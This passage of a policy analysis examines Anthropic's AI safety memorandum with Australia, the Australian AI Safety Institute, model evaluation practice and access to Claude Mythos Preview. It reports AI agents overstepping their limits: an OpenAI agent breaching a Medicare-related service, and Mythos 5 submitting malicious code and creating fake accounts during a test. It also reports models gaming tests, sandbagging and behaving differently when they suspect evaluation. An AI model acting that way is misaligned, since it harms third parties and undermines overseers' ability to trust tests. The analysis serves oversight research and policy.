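Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore, signed on 14 October, is a closer comparison. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that the company planned technical exchanges with Singapore's safety bodies on how to evaluate models, what standards the tests should meet and how to respond to incidents. It also offered work on skills and data from the Economic Index. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, signed the memorandum with Chng Kai Fong, the top official at Singapore's digital ministry.

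The Australian text omits model evaluation and incident response. The October agreement with Singapore may include them partly because AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken into several outside computer systems during the year. Koh reported, however, that Michael Sellitto, who had negotiated the Australian MOU, said at the launch that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased Anthropic models. Australian officials could reasonably ask Anthropic to add incident response to the subjects of its exchanges with them, because clause 2.1 is broad enough to include it.

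The Anthropic MOU looks least detailed when compared with a memorandum between two governments. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* sets a deadline of 30 days for each side to name its responsible officials and 180 days for the two to write a joint workplan. Had the Anthropic MOU set the same deadlines, Anthropic and the industry department would have exchanged contacts by 1 May 2026 and finished a workplan by 28 September. Either deadline would have given outsiders an early sign of whether work was under way.

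### From existing law towards a new one

In September 2024, well before the MOU, Australia's industry department, then under the minister Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to test their systems, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that they complied. The proposal also covered advanced general-purpose models such as Claude, on the ground that nobody can foresee all their uses. It left open whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a single AI act.

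In *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the December 2025 National AI Plan, the Australian Government made "established laws" the foundation for dealing with AI's risks and left each regulator responsible for its own field. For example, consumer law covers AI products, and the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices. The government also promised that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

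These laws mostly apply once someone in Australia uses or sells an AI system. They are poorly suited to what the plan calls upstream risks, which arise from how a developer builds and trains a model, often in another country. The plan assigned the Australian AI Safety Institute to monitor those risks but described no power for it to demand documents or access. The Institute would have to rely on developers' cooperation, and memoranda were a way to arrange it. In April 2026, the month of both federal memoranda, the Australian Government (2026) said again that it relies on existing law, in its response to a Senate committee on AI.

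The policy began to change on 15 July, when Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in *AI in Australia's interests* a set of Australian Standards for AI, to become law early in 2027, and an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to speed up the work. Information Age called it "a significant policy pivot". The standards mainly covered large data centres, which would have legal duties on power and water, and the protection of creative work from AI training. Six days later, GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reported that ministers also wanted to legislate a "digital duty of care". Testing of frontier models still relied largely on cooperation.

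A breach by an OpenAI agent changed that. On 18 June the agent, which was researching health statistics, broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Services Australia learned of the breach only from an email on 10 September, 84 days later. Albanese disclosed it in New York that month and ordered a review. In October, White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic appeared at the same hearing.

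On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and create a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework. The regulator could seek significant penalties.

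None of this was yet law, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted that the government had set no date for introducing the bill. Albanese also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the review had recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory, time-bound reporting rule. In early December 2026, Anthropic's dealings with Australia therefore still rested on existing law and the company's voluntary commitments.

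### The argument that memoranda are too weak

On the day of the signing, Walsh urged the government not to rely on an agreement that binds nobody. The Greens senator David Shoebridge made a similar point about the July plan, telling SBS that the Office of AI would have no statutory powers and that Albanese had offered only "a single door in his office". Shoebridge's objection applies at least as strongly to the MOU, which gives no official any power.

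The OpenAI breach is the best evidence for this view. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", although it described the company's later engagement as constructive. OpenAI was not a party to either of the April memoranda, so this was a failure of voluntary disclosure in general and did not test the MOU itself. (It did sign with South Australia between the breach and the email, but the date on which it discovered the breach is a separate question.)

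If Claude had broken into the same service and Anthropic had also waited 84 days to report it, the company would not have broken any specific undertaking in the MOU. Clause 2.1 concerns "a shared understanding" of emerging risks, so a prompt report would have been well within its spirit, but the clause sets no deadline and does not mention incidents. The critics are therefore right about the text on incident reporting. In Singapore, Sellitto said the company would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves Anthropic to decide what is responsible.

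A different complaint is that memoranda delay regulation because ministers can point to an agreement when someone asks for a law. Albanese came close to making this argument in July, when he warned against trying to reopen negotiations later. "We cannot revisit this issue after companies have built whatever they want," he said in remarks quoted by McHugh. Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, backed the July announcement but worried that fast approvals for data centres would deepen public mistrust of AI.

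The texts and dates offer less support for this complaint. Neither April memorandum limits what Parliament may do, and both rule out special treatment in regulatory decisions. The government had chosen to rely on existing law four months before it signed with Anthropic, so the MOU cannot have caused that choice. It announced the data centre standards 15 weeks after the signing, and the duties for frontier companies within eight months. The MOU may still have made ministers feel less urgency in between, but the public evidence does not settle whether it did.

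Overstating the commitments may be a bigger danger than delay. Austrade tells foreign investors that AI companies' growth in Australia is "backed by formal commitments to standards", and that Anthropic is "directing funds" into research, although Anthropic announced mostly API credits. A reader could easily conclude that Australia has more control over these companies than it does.

### The argument that they bring cooperation sooner

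Supporters point out that developers know most about their own models. The review by the prime minister's department accepts this and calls close cooperation with industry the foundation of Australia's approach to cyber security. Speaking for Anthropic in Singapore, Mann said that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", and that work with safety institutes helps to find out. Elizabeth Whitelock, chief executive of the Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, welcomed the MOU in comments carried by Shepparton News. She said global partnerships were critical but "must be anchored in national priorities". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources hoped to gain influence as well as information, and wrote that working with Anthropic would "open opportunities to influence global AI development".

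The MOU had a time advantage over legislation. It allowed technical exchanges from April 2026, while the first of the new AI laws was not due until early 2027. That gave the Institute at least nine months in which it could learn how Anthropic tests its models, which would be useful preparation for a regulator that has to judge such tests. But the MOU permits early cooperation without requiring it, so its text doesn't show whether officials used those months.

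Legal powers also do not guarantee that regulators get information. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models, yet has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos. Regulators still need staff who know what to ask for, and companies can comply slowly. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor objected more broadly to the government's approach, telling SBS that the Office of AI would mean "more bureaucracy" and hinder Australia's use of the technology.

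The Expectations are perhaps the best example of a voluntary arrangement becoming a basis for binding rules. Anthropic and Microsoft accepted them in April, when they were only policy. In July the government said its legislated standards would build on them. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework that is meant to simplify approvals as well as impose requirements, and whose details are still subject to consultation. A company that has publicly promised to align with the Expectations will find it harder to oppose similar rules in a bill, although it could still object if the final rules were stricter.

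Government officials never treated the MOU as sufficient. They called it "a good start" in their talking points for the April meeting (Australian Government, 2026). The November review went further and recommended "constructive cooperation underpinned by requirements for prompt and detailed information sharing". It also recommended staff exchanges with AI developers, and that the government keep encouraging developers to do research and safety work in Australia, because this would give it more leverage over them. Clause 2.2 of the MOU, on expansion and research, could serve the same purpose.

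If Parliament passes the proposed duties, the MOU will matter less for incident reports and independent evaluation, because Anthropic would have to comply anyway. Clause 3.3 would also become largely redundant once the Expectations were law. The MOU would still be useful for things that are hard to write into a statute, such as research on the economy, staff exchanges, and frank conversations about future models.

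## Sharing safety findings and testing models together

The Australian AI Safety Institute is responsible for the government's part in the technical exchanges in clause 2.1 and the joint evaluations that Anthropic added in its announcement. Officials were still setting up the institute when Ayres signed the memorandum.

### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in late November 2025, about a week before it released the National AI Plan. On its website, the Institute lists three goals: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and to shape the development and governance of AI "in Australia's interests". It gives advice and is not a regulator. Its technical partners include CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic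 intelligence and cyber security.

Kate Conroy, a philosopher who previously led AI work in the Royal Australian Air Force, heads the Institute. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech in Sydney, Charlton said that Professor Paul Salmon would start that month as head of its safety science research. The team also included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Charlton did not say how many staff the Institute had.

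The Institute's budget is small. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported from a Senate hearing that it had A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million for the financial year then under way. (ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts the total at A$29.4 million.) The average is about A$7.5 million a year, roughly a sixteenth of UK AISI's A$120 million. Canada's institute has A$50 million over five years. David Pocock, an independent senator, questioned the modest funding at the hearing. Ayres called it a "substantial investment" and said the Institute would get stronger over time. On this budget, the Institute cannot repeat the range of tests that UK AISI runs, and would do better to pick a few risks and use other people's tools. UK AISI has released much of its testing software for anyone to use.

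The Institute seems to have started later than planned. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of FOI documents from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes a submission in which officials told Ayres that in-house testing of frontier models would be running by 30 April 2026. On 25 May the department still described the Institute as "currently being established". In July Charlton said it was testing frontier models with technical partners "in its first month of operations". The website now mentions in-house specialists, but it is unclear how much of the testing they do.

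The Institute had published little of its own research by then. Its website describes its publications as reports and joint testing exercises to which Australia has contributed. At least one of these, on data leaks, fraud and cyber attacks by AI agents, came out in July 2025, before the Institute existed. Two newer projects were under way in July 2026. In one, the Institute was working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study what can go wrong when many agents from different businesses interact. CSIRO was leading the other, on how people can oversee and check very capable systems, and Charlton expected results later in the year.

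Australia is also a founding member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's members run tests together and try to agree on good methods, most recently at a meeting in Seoul in July. Their joint tests have checked how models perform in different languages. The network gives Australia methods and experienced colleagues, but developers still decide who may test an unreleased model.

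### How an evaluation works, and how it fails

Testers choose a risk, agree on access with the developer, build tasks, draw out the model's full ability, score it, then tell the developer what they found and publish the results. UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 in mid-2026 is a useful example because part of it went badly wrong and both sides wrote about it afterwards.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which it had to get a protected piece of data (the flag) out of a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created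 fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. This is a supply-chain attack, since the code would have reached everyone who installed the software. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Testers have to start with a risk and a question about it. They need different tests to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do when nobody stops it, and how well its safeguards hold against a user who wants help with something harmful. UK AISI's challenge measured hacking ability, but its most important result was about what the model would do, which the score was not designed to capture. The usual mistake is to choose a risk because it is easy to measure. An Australian team may do better to choose one that bigger institutes neglect, and interacting agents, the subject of a Gradient Institute project, look like a reasonable candidate.

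The next step is getting access to the model. Anybody can pay to test a released model, but a government needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased version, to test one without its usual safeguards, or to get "white-box" access, which lets testers examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, which an ordinary customer presumably could not have done. The government and the developer also have to agree on who may see the results, how testers will protect the model, and how long testers have. An evaluation can fail at this stage if access comes too late for the findings to affect the release, or if the model changes after the test. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Claude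 Mythos Preview outperformed earlier ones about a month after the model's launch.

When building tasks, testers must trade realism against containment. A list of questions is safe and takes few resources, but it reveals little about how an agent will behave over several hours. A cyber range, which simulates an organisation's network and requires a long chain of steps, is much closer to a real attack. UK AISI had deliberately connected its challenge to the internet, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and has since stopped doing so. An agent in a closed test environment can still learn about its testers. In one experiment listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent in such an environment identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

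In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends giving agents few permissions, using credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards, and the Mythos 5 runs support that warning.

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, involves giving it suitable tools, good instructions, repeated attempts and enough computing time. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed both the capability it measured and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A poorly funded institute could therefore report that a model was harmless only because it had run out of money for testing. Models may also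 underperform on purpose, and UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a computer can check whether the model found the flag, but how the model found it also matters. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting flags would also have missed what happened in the nine Mythos 5 runs, so the records have to be read by a person or by another model, whose judgments then need checking.

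A few successful runs can show that a model is able to do something, but a small number of attempts gives only a rough idea of how often it will succeed. Shah quoted UK AISI's results for the newer Mythos Preview, which completed one cyber range in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate on the harder range is about 11% to 60%. For the nine bad runs out of 43, the interval for the rate of bad runs is about 11% to 35%.

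The testers then report to the developer. They can share full records or only a summary, and they can choose whether to let the company comment on a draft. According to a UK government factsheet, AI companies use UK AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, which would be hard to do with only a score. But a developer who helps interpret the results may also soften them. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI and Anthropic analysed the model's behaviour separately and published their analyses on the same day, 23 October, so readers can compare the two. That seems a good arrangement for an Australian test as well.

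Both sides should agree on what they will publish before they know the results, since either might want to withhold embarrassing ones. Full details of a successful attack could help criminals, but the public learns nothing useful from a statement that "testing took place". UK AISI identified the Mythos 5 incident in July and published a report on 4 August that included its own part in the failure. The longer analysis of the model followed in October.

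### When a model suspects a test

Even a well-run evaluation can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as people intend, including when it could gain something by deceiving them or ignoring a limit.

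Suppose a model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, but misbehaved in 10% of cases when it did not. If it suspected a test 96% of the time in testing, the testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of cases (10% of the remaining 4%), while people using it for ordinary work, where it suspected nothing, would see it in 10%.

Adding runs helps less when few of them are informative. Out of 500 runs, the model would be free of suspicion in about 20. If it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspicious could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all 500 runs had been informative and the model had behaved well in every one, the limit would have been about 0.6%.

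These sums assume the worst about the model. UK AISI's figure counts cases in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, but what matters is how often that suspicion changes what the model does. A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being watched.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that a model's awareness of being tested is sometimes connected to its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), gives the company's figures. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how far any awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus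 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because nobody can correct the results for this effect without an estimate of it. The 43% should not be read as an update of UK AISI's 96%, since the two figures come from different tests and count different things.

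Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the cyber evaluation in simulation for UK AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The people in the original incident were real, so believing "this is only a test" doesn't excuse an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

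A good test result is therefore much less valuable to a government, though a bad one is still informative. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with this. White-box access lets them look for suspicion that the model does not put into words, and alter the model's internal activity during a test to see whether its behaviour changes. Australia would have to negotiate for such access and would need staff who could use it.

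*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, uses an earlier Anthropic figure to draw a different conclusion. Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. This happened most in the most important scenarios, such as those about resisting shutdown. The think tank wants governments to rely less on pre-release tests and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and handling incidents well. This approach may suit Australia better, because tracking real-world harms is already part of the Australian AI Safety Institute's remit, and Anthropic could use a technical exchange to share what it learns from monitoring Claude without giving anyone early access.

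### Access in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan

Anthropic compared its work with Australia to its arrangements with the safety institutes of these three countries, but the public evidence that they get early access to models varies a lot between institutes.

| Country | Public evidence | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK in 2024; US officials want to review new frontier models before foreign partners see them | Yes |
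| United Kingdom | Tests of several pre-release Claude models, from 2024 to Mythos 5.2 | Usually, with a gap in September 2026 |
| Japan | Anthropic's statement that an arrangement exists | Not established |
| Australia | Clause 2.1, which does not mention access to models | Not promised |

The British arrangement is the best documented, and UK AISI has described it as a voluntary collaboration. Some of its tests cover risks other than hacking. In one set, UK AISI checked whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them for it. A model that did this could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect, and finding out before release gives the developer time to respond.

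The only source for the claim that Japan gets early access is one sentence in Anthropic's announcement, which covers all three countries together. That sentence is not enough to conclude that Japan's institute tests Claude models before their release.

UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models proved less secure than it had looked. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Only American vetting organisations had received the model. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. These models included Claude Opus 5.5,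 which Anthropic launched on 22 September. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That statement is hard to reconcile with Jones's report that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra model at the start of September.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. UK AISI's results for the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 suggest that Anthropic did so.

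Anthropic might promise the Australian AI Safety Institute early access in good faith and still withhold a model because the US government asked it to. UK AISI has a much larger budget and a longer record of testing Claude, but neither prevented this from happening to it in September. An Australian agreement on access would need to cover what happens if a third government objects. At the least, Anthropic could commit to telling the Institute when it is withholding a model and why.

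Australia may also learn about Claude indirectly. On 25 May in Canberra, Charlton and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum between their two countries' institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* lists shared information on the capabilities of frontier models, joint work on testing methods, and possible staff exchanges, but not access to models. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes did include access, and the two tested Claude together later that year. Through this memorandum, Australian officials might see British findings about a Claude model months before they could test one themselves, although UK AISI's confidentiality terms with Anthropic could limit what it passes on. A staff exchange might be worth more to a new institute than any single result, because people learn most of the steps in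 an evaluation by doing them.

### What Australia and Anthropic have discussed

The agenda for the "Technical AI Safety Discussion" is the fullest evidence of what the government wanted to ask Anthropic about safety. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released part of the agenda.

| Time | Subject |
|---|---|
| 4:00–4:10 | Introductions and the aim of the discussion |
| 4:10–4:25 | Anthropic's experience of putting its Responsible Scaling Policy and "Constitutional AI" into practice; how it tests for misuse and monitors models after release |
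| 4:25–4:40 | How Anthropic helps governments to adopt AI safely and prepare to regulate it; "reporting protocols for potential crisis impacting public safety" |
| 4:40–4:55 | Withheld on national security grounds |
| 4:55–5:00 | Summary and close |

The second item was to cover red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and Anthropic's evaluation methods. Australian officials could learn a good deal from that in 15 minutes, but any proposal for a joint test could only have been in the withheld item.

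Crisis reporting and another broad subject were given fifteen minutes between them. That is enough time to ask whether Anthropic has a procedure, but not to agree on one. A usable protocol would define what counts as a crisis, name a contact on each side who can be reached at any hour, and set a deadline and required contents for the first report. The agenda item predates the OpenAI agent's breach in June, so officials had seen the need for a protocol before that incident made it obvious.

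It is unclear whether the meeting took place. The released papers contain no minutes, and staff were still forwarding the email with suggested themes on 31 March, the day before the signing. There is also no public sign that Anthropic and the government later agreed on a crisis protocol.

No joint evaluation of a Claude model by Anthropic and the Australian AI Safety Institute appears to have become public by early December 2026, leaving aside Australia's access to Claude Mythos Preview. There is also no published account of what Anthropic has told the Institute about its models. The Institute comes closest on its website, listing "collaborating on AI safety and security under memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs" among its activities without naming a company, model or date.

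Charlton's claim in a July speech that the Institute was "testing the most powerful models on the planet" is not evidence of a joint evaluation either. The speech named no developer, and the Institute could have tested released models as a paying customer. Work under clause 2.1 may well be confidential, since much of what a developer would tell a government about a new model's dangers is unsuitable for publication. But the government could disclose the dates and general subjects of its exchanges with Anthropic, and whether the Institute had tested a model before release, without revealing that information.

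## Australia's access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six days after the signing, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from general release. Australian agencies had an obvious use for the model, but the MOU did not entitle them to access. Access was therefore the first practical test of the relationship.

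Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a restricted programme in which they use it to find and fix software flaws. About 50 organisations, most of them American, got access first. They included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Information Age reported that only the American and British governments had access at that stage.

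### How Australian agencies and regulators responded

In April, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) advised businesses and government bodies to adopt strong basic security and to use AI to look for their own weaknesses. It acknowledged that no measure gives complete protection. When Information Age asked whether it had sought access to Mythos Preview, ASD did not answer directly.

Three financial authorities told the magazine that they were "closely monitoring" the model or the developments around it. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the central bank, had discussed frontier models with the government, other regulators and financial firms. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, was exchanging intelligence with much the same groups. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, was assessing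 how the model might affect the Australian market, and expected licensed firms to protect their customers from inadequate controls. Libatique reports in *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* that APRA had already warned the firms it regulates about shortfalls in how they govern AI.

This was sensible, but the regulators could do little else. JPMorganChase could run the model on its own systems, while Australian regulators had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners reported. Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security researcher, thought the focus on one model was a mistake. O'Reilly told Information Age that people could already get similar results from public models with the right software around them, and that companies expecting 12 to 18 months to prepare were wrong. If O'Reilly was right, the advice to fix basic security was urgent with or without access to Mythos.

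Australians also benefited from Glasswing before they joined it, because when Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw, the update reaches Australian computers too. But Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology website, pointed out that outsiders become safer where a partner maintains their software and more exposed everywhere else. Australia's own access therefore matters most for systems that no partner maintains, such as an old one used by a single Australian agency.

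Anthropic reportedly briefed government agencies in the weeks after the announcement, without giving them the model. If those briefings included Australian agencies, they come closer than anything else publicly known to a technical exchange under clause 2.1.

### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that they were based in more than 15 countries, that the company had worked closely with the US government beforehand, and that each organisation had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and added industries such as power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

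An ASD spokesperson welcomed the inclusion of Australia's government and private companies. Anthropic confirmed that Australian organisations would take part, but would not name them or the other new countries. It told the technology news site iTnews that access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or that build or run systems in core sectors, including financial services and national security. According to iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*, participants are free to say that they take part. A journalist or member of parliament can therefore ask a bank or a water utility whether it is a participant, and it cannot cite a ban by Anthropic as a reason not to answer.

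These statements leave out how many Australian organisations were admitted, when each began using the model, and on what terms. ASD was among those admitted. Its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry on 18 September that the agency had access to "the most advanced frontier models available", as reported in Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026).

### Did the MOU make any difference?

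Australia waited eight weeks from the model's announcement to the expansion, and longer if the security checks took time. There is no public evidence that the MOU shortened the wait, and the timing is only a weak clue.

Most of the evidence suggests that the memorandum did not get Australia access sooner. The *Financial Times*, as cited by Information Age, reported that eleven other countries were joining in the same round, including France, Germany, India and Japan. Anthropic already had an arrangement with Japan's safety institute when it signed with Australia, so if such agreements led to earlier access, Japan should have joined earlier. Britain did join earlier, but it had been testing Claude models since 2024. A working relationship may matter more than a signed agreement, although one case is limited evidence.

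However, the reported list does not include Canada or New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Australia, Britain and the United States. If they were left out, being a close ally was not enough to get access, which would be slight evidence that the MOU may have helped Australia. But the list is probably incomplete, since it comes to twelve countries with Australia and Anthropic had written of more than 15.

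The US government probably mattered more than either. In April Anthropic told Information Age that it was "coordinating closely with the US government on the timing, scope, and structure" of foreign access. At one point Anthropic asked to add more partners and the US government refused, according to The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*. At most, the MOU could have influenced whether Anthropic wanted to include Australia.

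The date an Australian agency first asked for access, and the route the request took, would be better evidence. If the industry department made the request and cited the MOU, the agreement was at least useful as an introduction. If ASD arranged everything through its American counterparts, the MOU probably played no part. An Anthropic list of proposed countries from before 1 April would also help. The industry department's emails from April to June are the most promising source. The released parts of the ministers' brief for the signing, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), do not mention the model, although its existence had leaked before Anthropic announced it.

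### Access for defence and access for evaluation

Australia's admission to Glasswing did not carry out Anthropic's promise of joint evaluations. The two kinds of access answer different questions.

| | Access for defence | Access for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is wrong with our software? | What can this model do, and do its safeguards hold? |
| Natural user | ASD, banks, utilities, software suppliers | The Australian AI Safety Institute |
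| When it is most useful | As long as flaws remain unfixed | Before the model's release |
| Basis | Project Glasswing's terms | Anthropic's announcement; the MOU does not mention it |
| Position by early December 2026 | Confirmed in June | No public sign of it for Mythos Preview |

An agency that spends months scanning its code with Mythos Preview will learn something about the model's abilities, but not how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, because a defender has no reason to try. In June, Anthropic said safety testers would be among the groups given priority in later expansions of access. That could have allowed the Australian AI Safety Institute to get access.

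Bradshaw, the ASD chief, appears to want both kinds. At the September hearing, she suggested that Australia could require AI companies to give the government early access to their newest models, so that it could test them and suggest safety improvements. Bradshaw would have had less reason to raise this if she thought the MOU was already providing it.

ASD would also like earlier notice of incidents involving AI models. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems during cyber security tests, and it is unclear whether the company told Australian authorities separately. Bradshaw told the hearing that ASD was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about events of this kind. Anthropic may therefore have told ASD privately, but the remark does not suggest a regular channel. Xinhua's *Australia missing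 early warning system for AI threats* (2026) reports that Bradshaw had said a few days earlier that Australia lacked a formal early warning system for AI. On 6 October Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Anthropic may therefore have seen no need to notify the government, though Orr's answer did not cover Australian companies. Kaye's *Anthropic tells Australia it’s open to laws requiring reporting* (2026) reports that the company's executives also said they were open to a law requiring disclosure. Even so, a briefing on these incidents would have been an easy way to use clause 2.1. Anyone checking whether Anthropic gave one could ask for a dated message to ASD or the Institute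 from before each public disclosure.

### The argument that Australia cannot assume access

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank, publishes a commentary site called The Strategist. Its article on the lessons of Mythos argues roughly as follows:

1. A model that is powerful for good uses tends to be powerful for bad ones, so models become riskier as they improve.
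2. Governments want to control risky technology that their own companies build. They also gain from exclusivity, because a rival with the same model could repair the flaws that their spies exploit.
3. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China.
4. The United States does not share everything with its allies. Australia could buy the F-35 fighter but not the F-22.
5. Australia therefore cannot count on access, and may have to negotiate for it government to government.

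Events in June supported the conclusion. Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within 72 hours, the US government ordered it to restrict foreign nationals' access to them, according to The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026). The White House said it was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* explains that Anthropic had no other way to comply, because it knows roughly where its users are but not their citizenship. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Glasswing partners had moved to Mythos 5 on the day of its release. If that is right, Australian defenders may have lost their new model after about three days, and it is not clear whether they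 could go back to the old one.

The US government later lifted the controls, so the episode shows that it can interrupt access but not that it wants to exclude allies permanently. It also has a reason to give allies access, since Americans and Australians run much of the same software. The weakest part of the argument is exclusivity, which may not last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Australia would then be arguing about months of delay with each new model, though those months can still matter a great deal to defenders.

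The comparison with fighter aircraft understates the problem. An air force can keep flying a fighter it has already received for a while if the seller changes its mind about the sale, but access to a model running on American servers can end the same day.

### The case for managed dependence

The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney accepts that access is uncertain and proposes bargaining over it. Merchant, whose report for the centre called for stronger memoranda with AI companies, describes this as "managed dependence".

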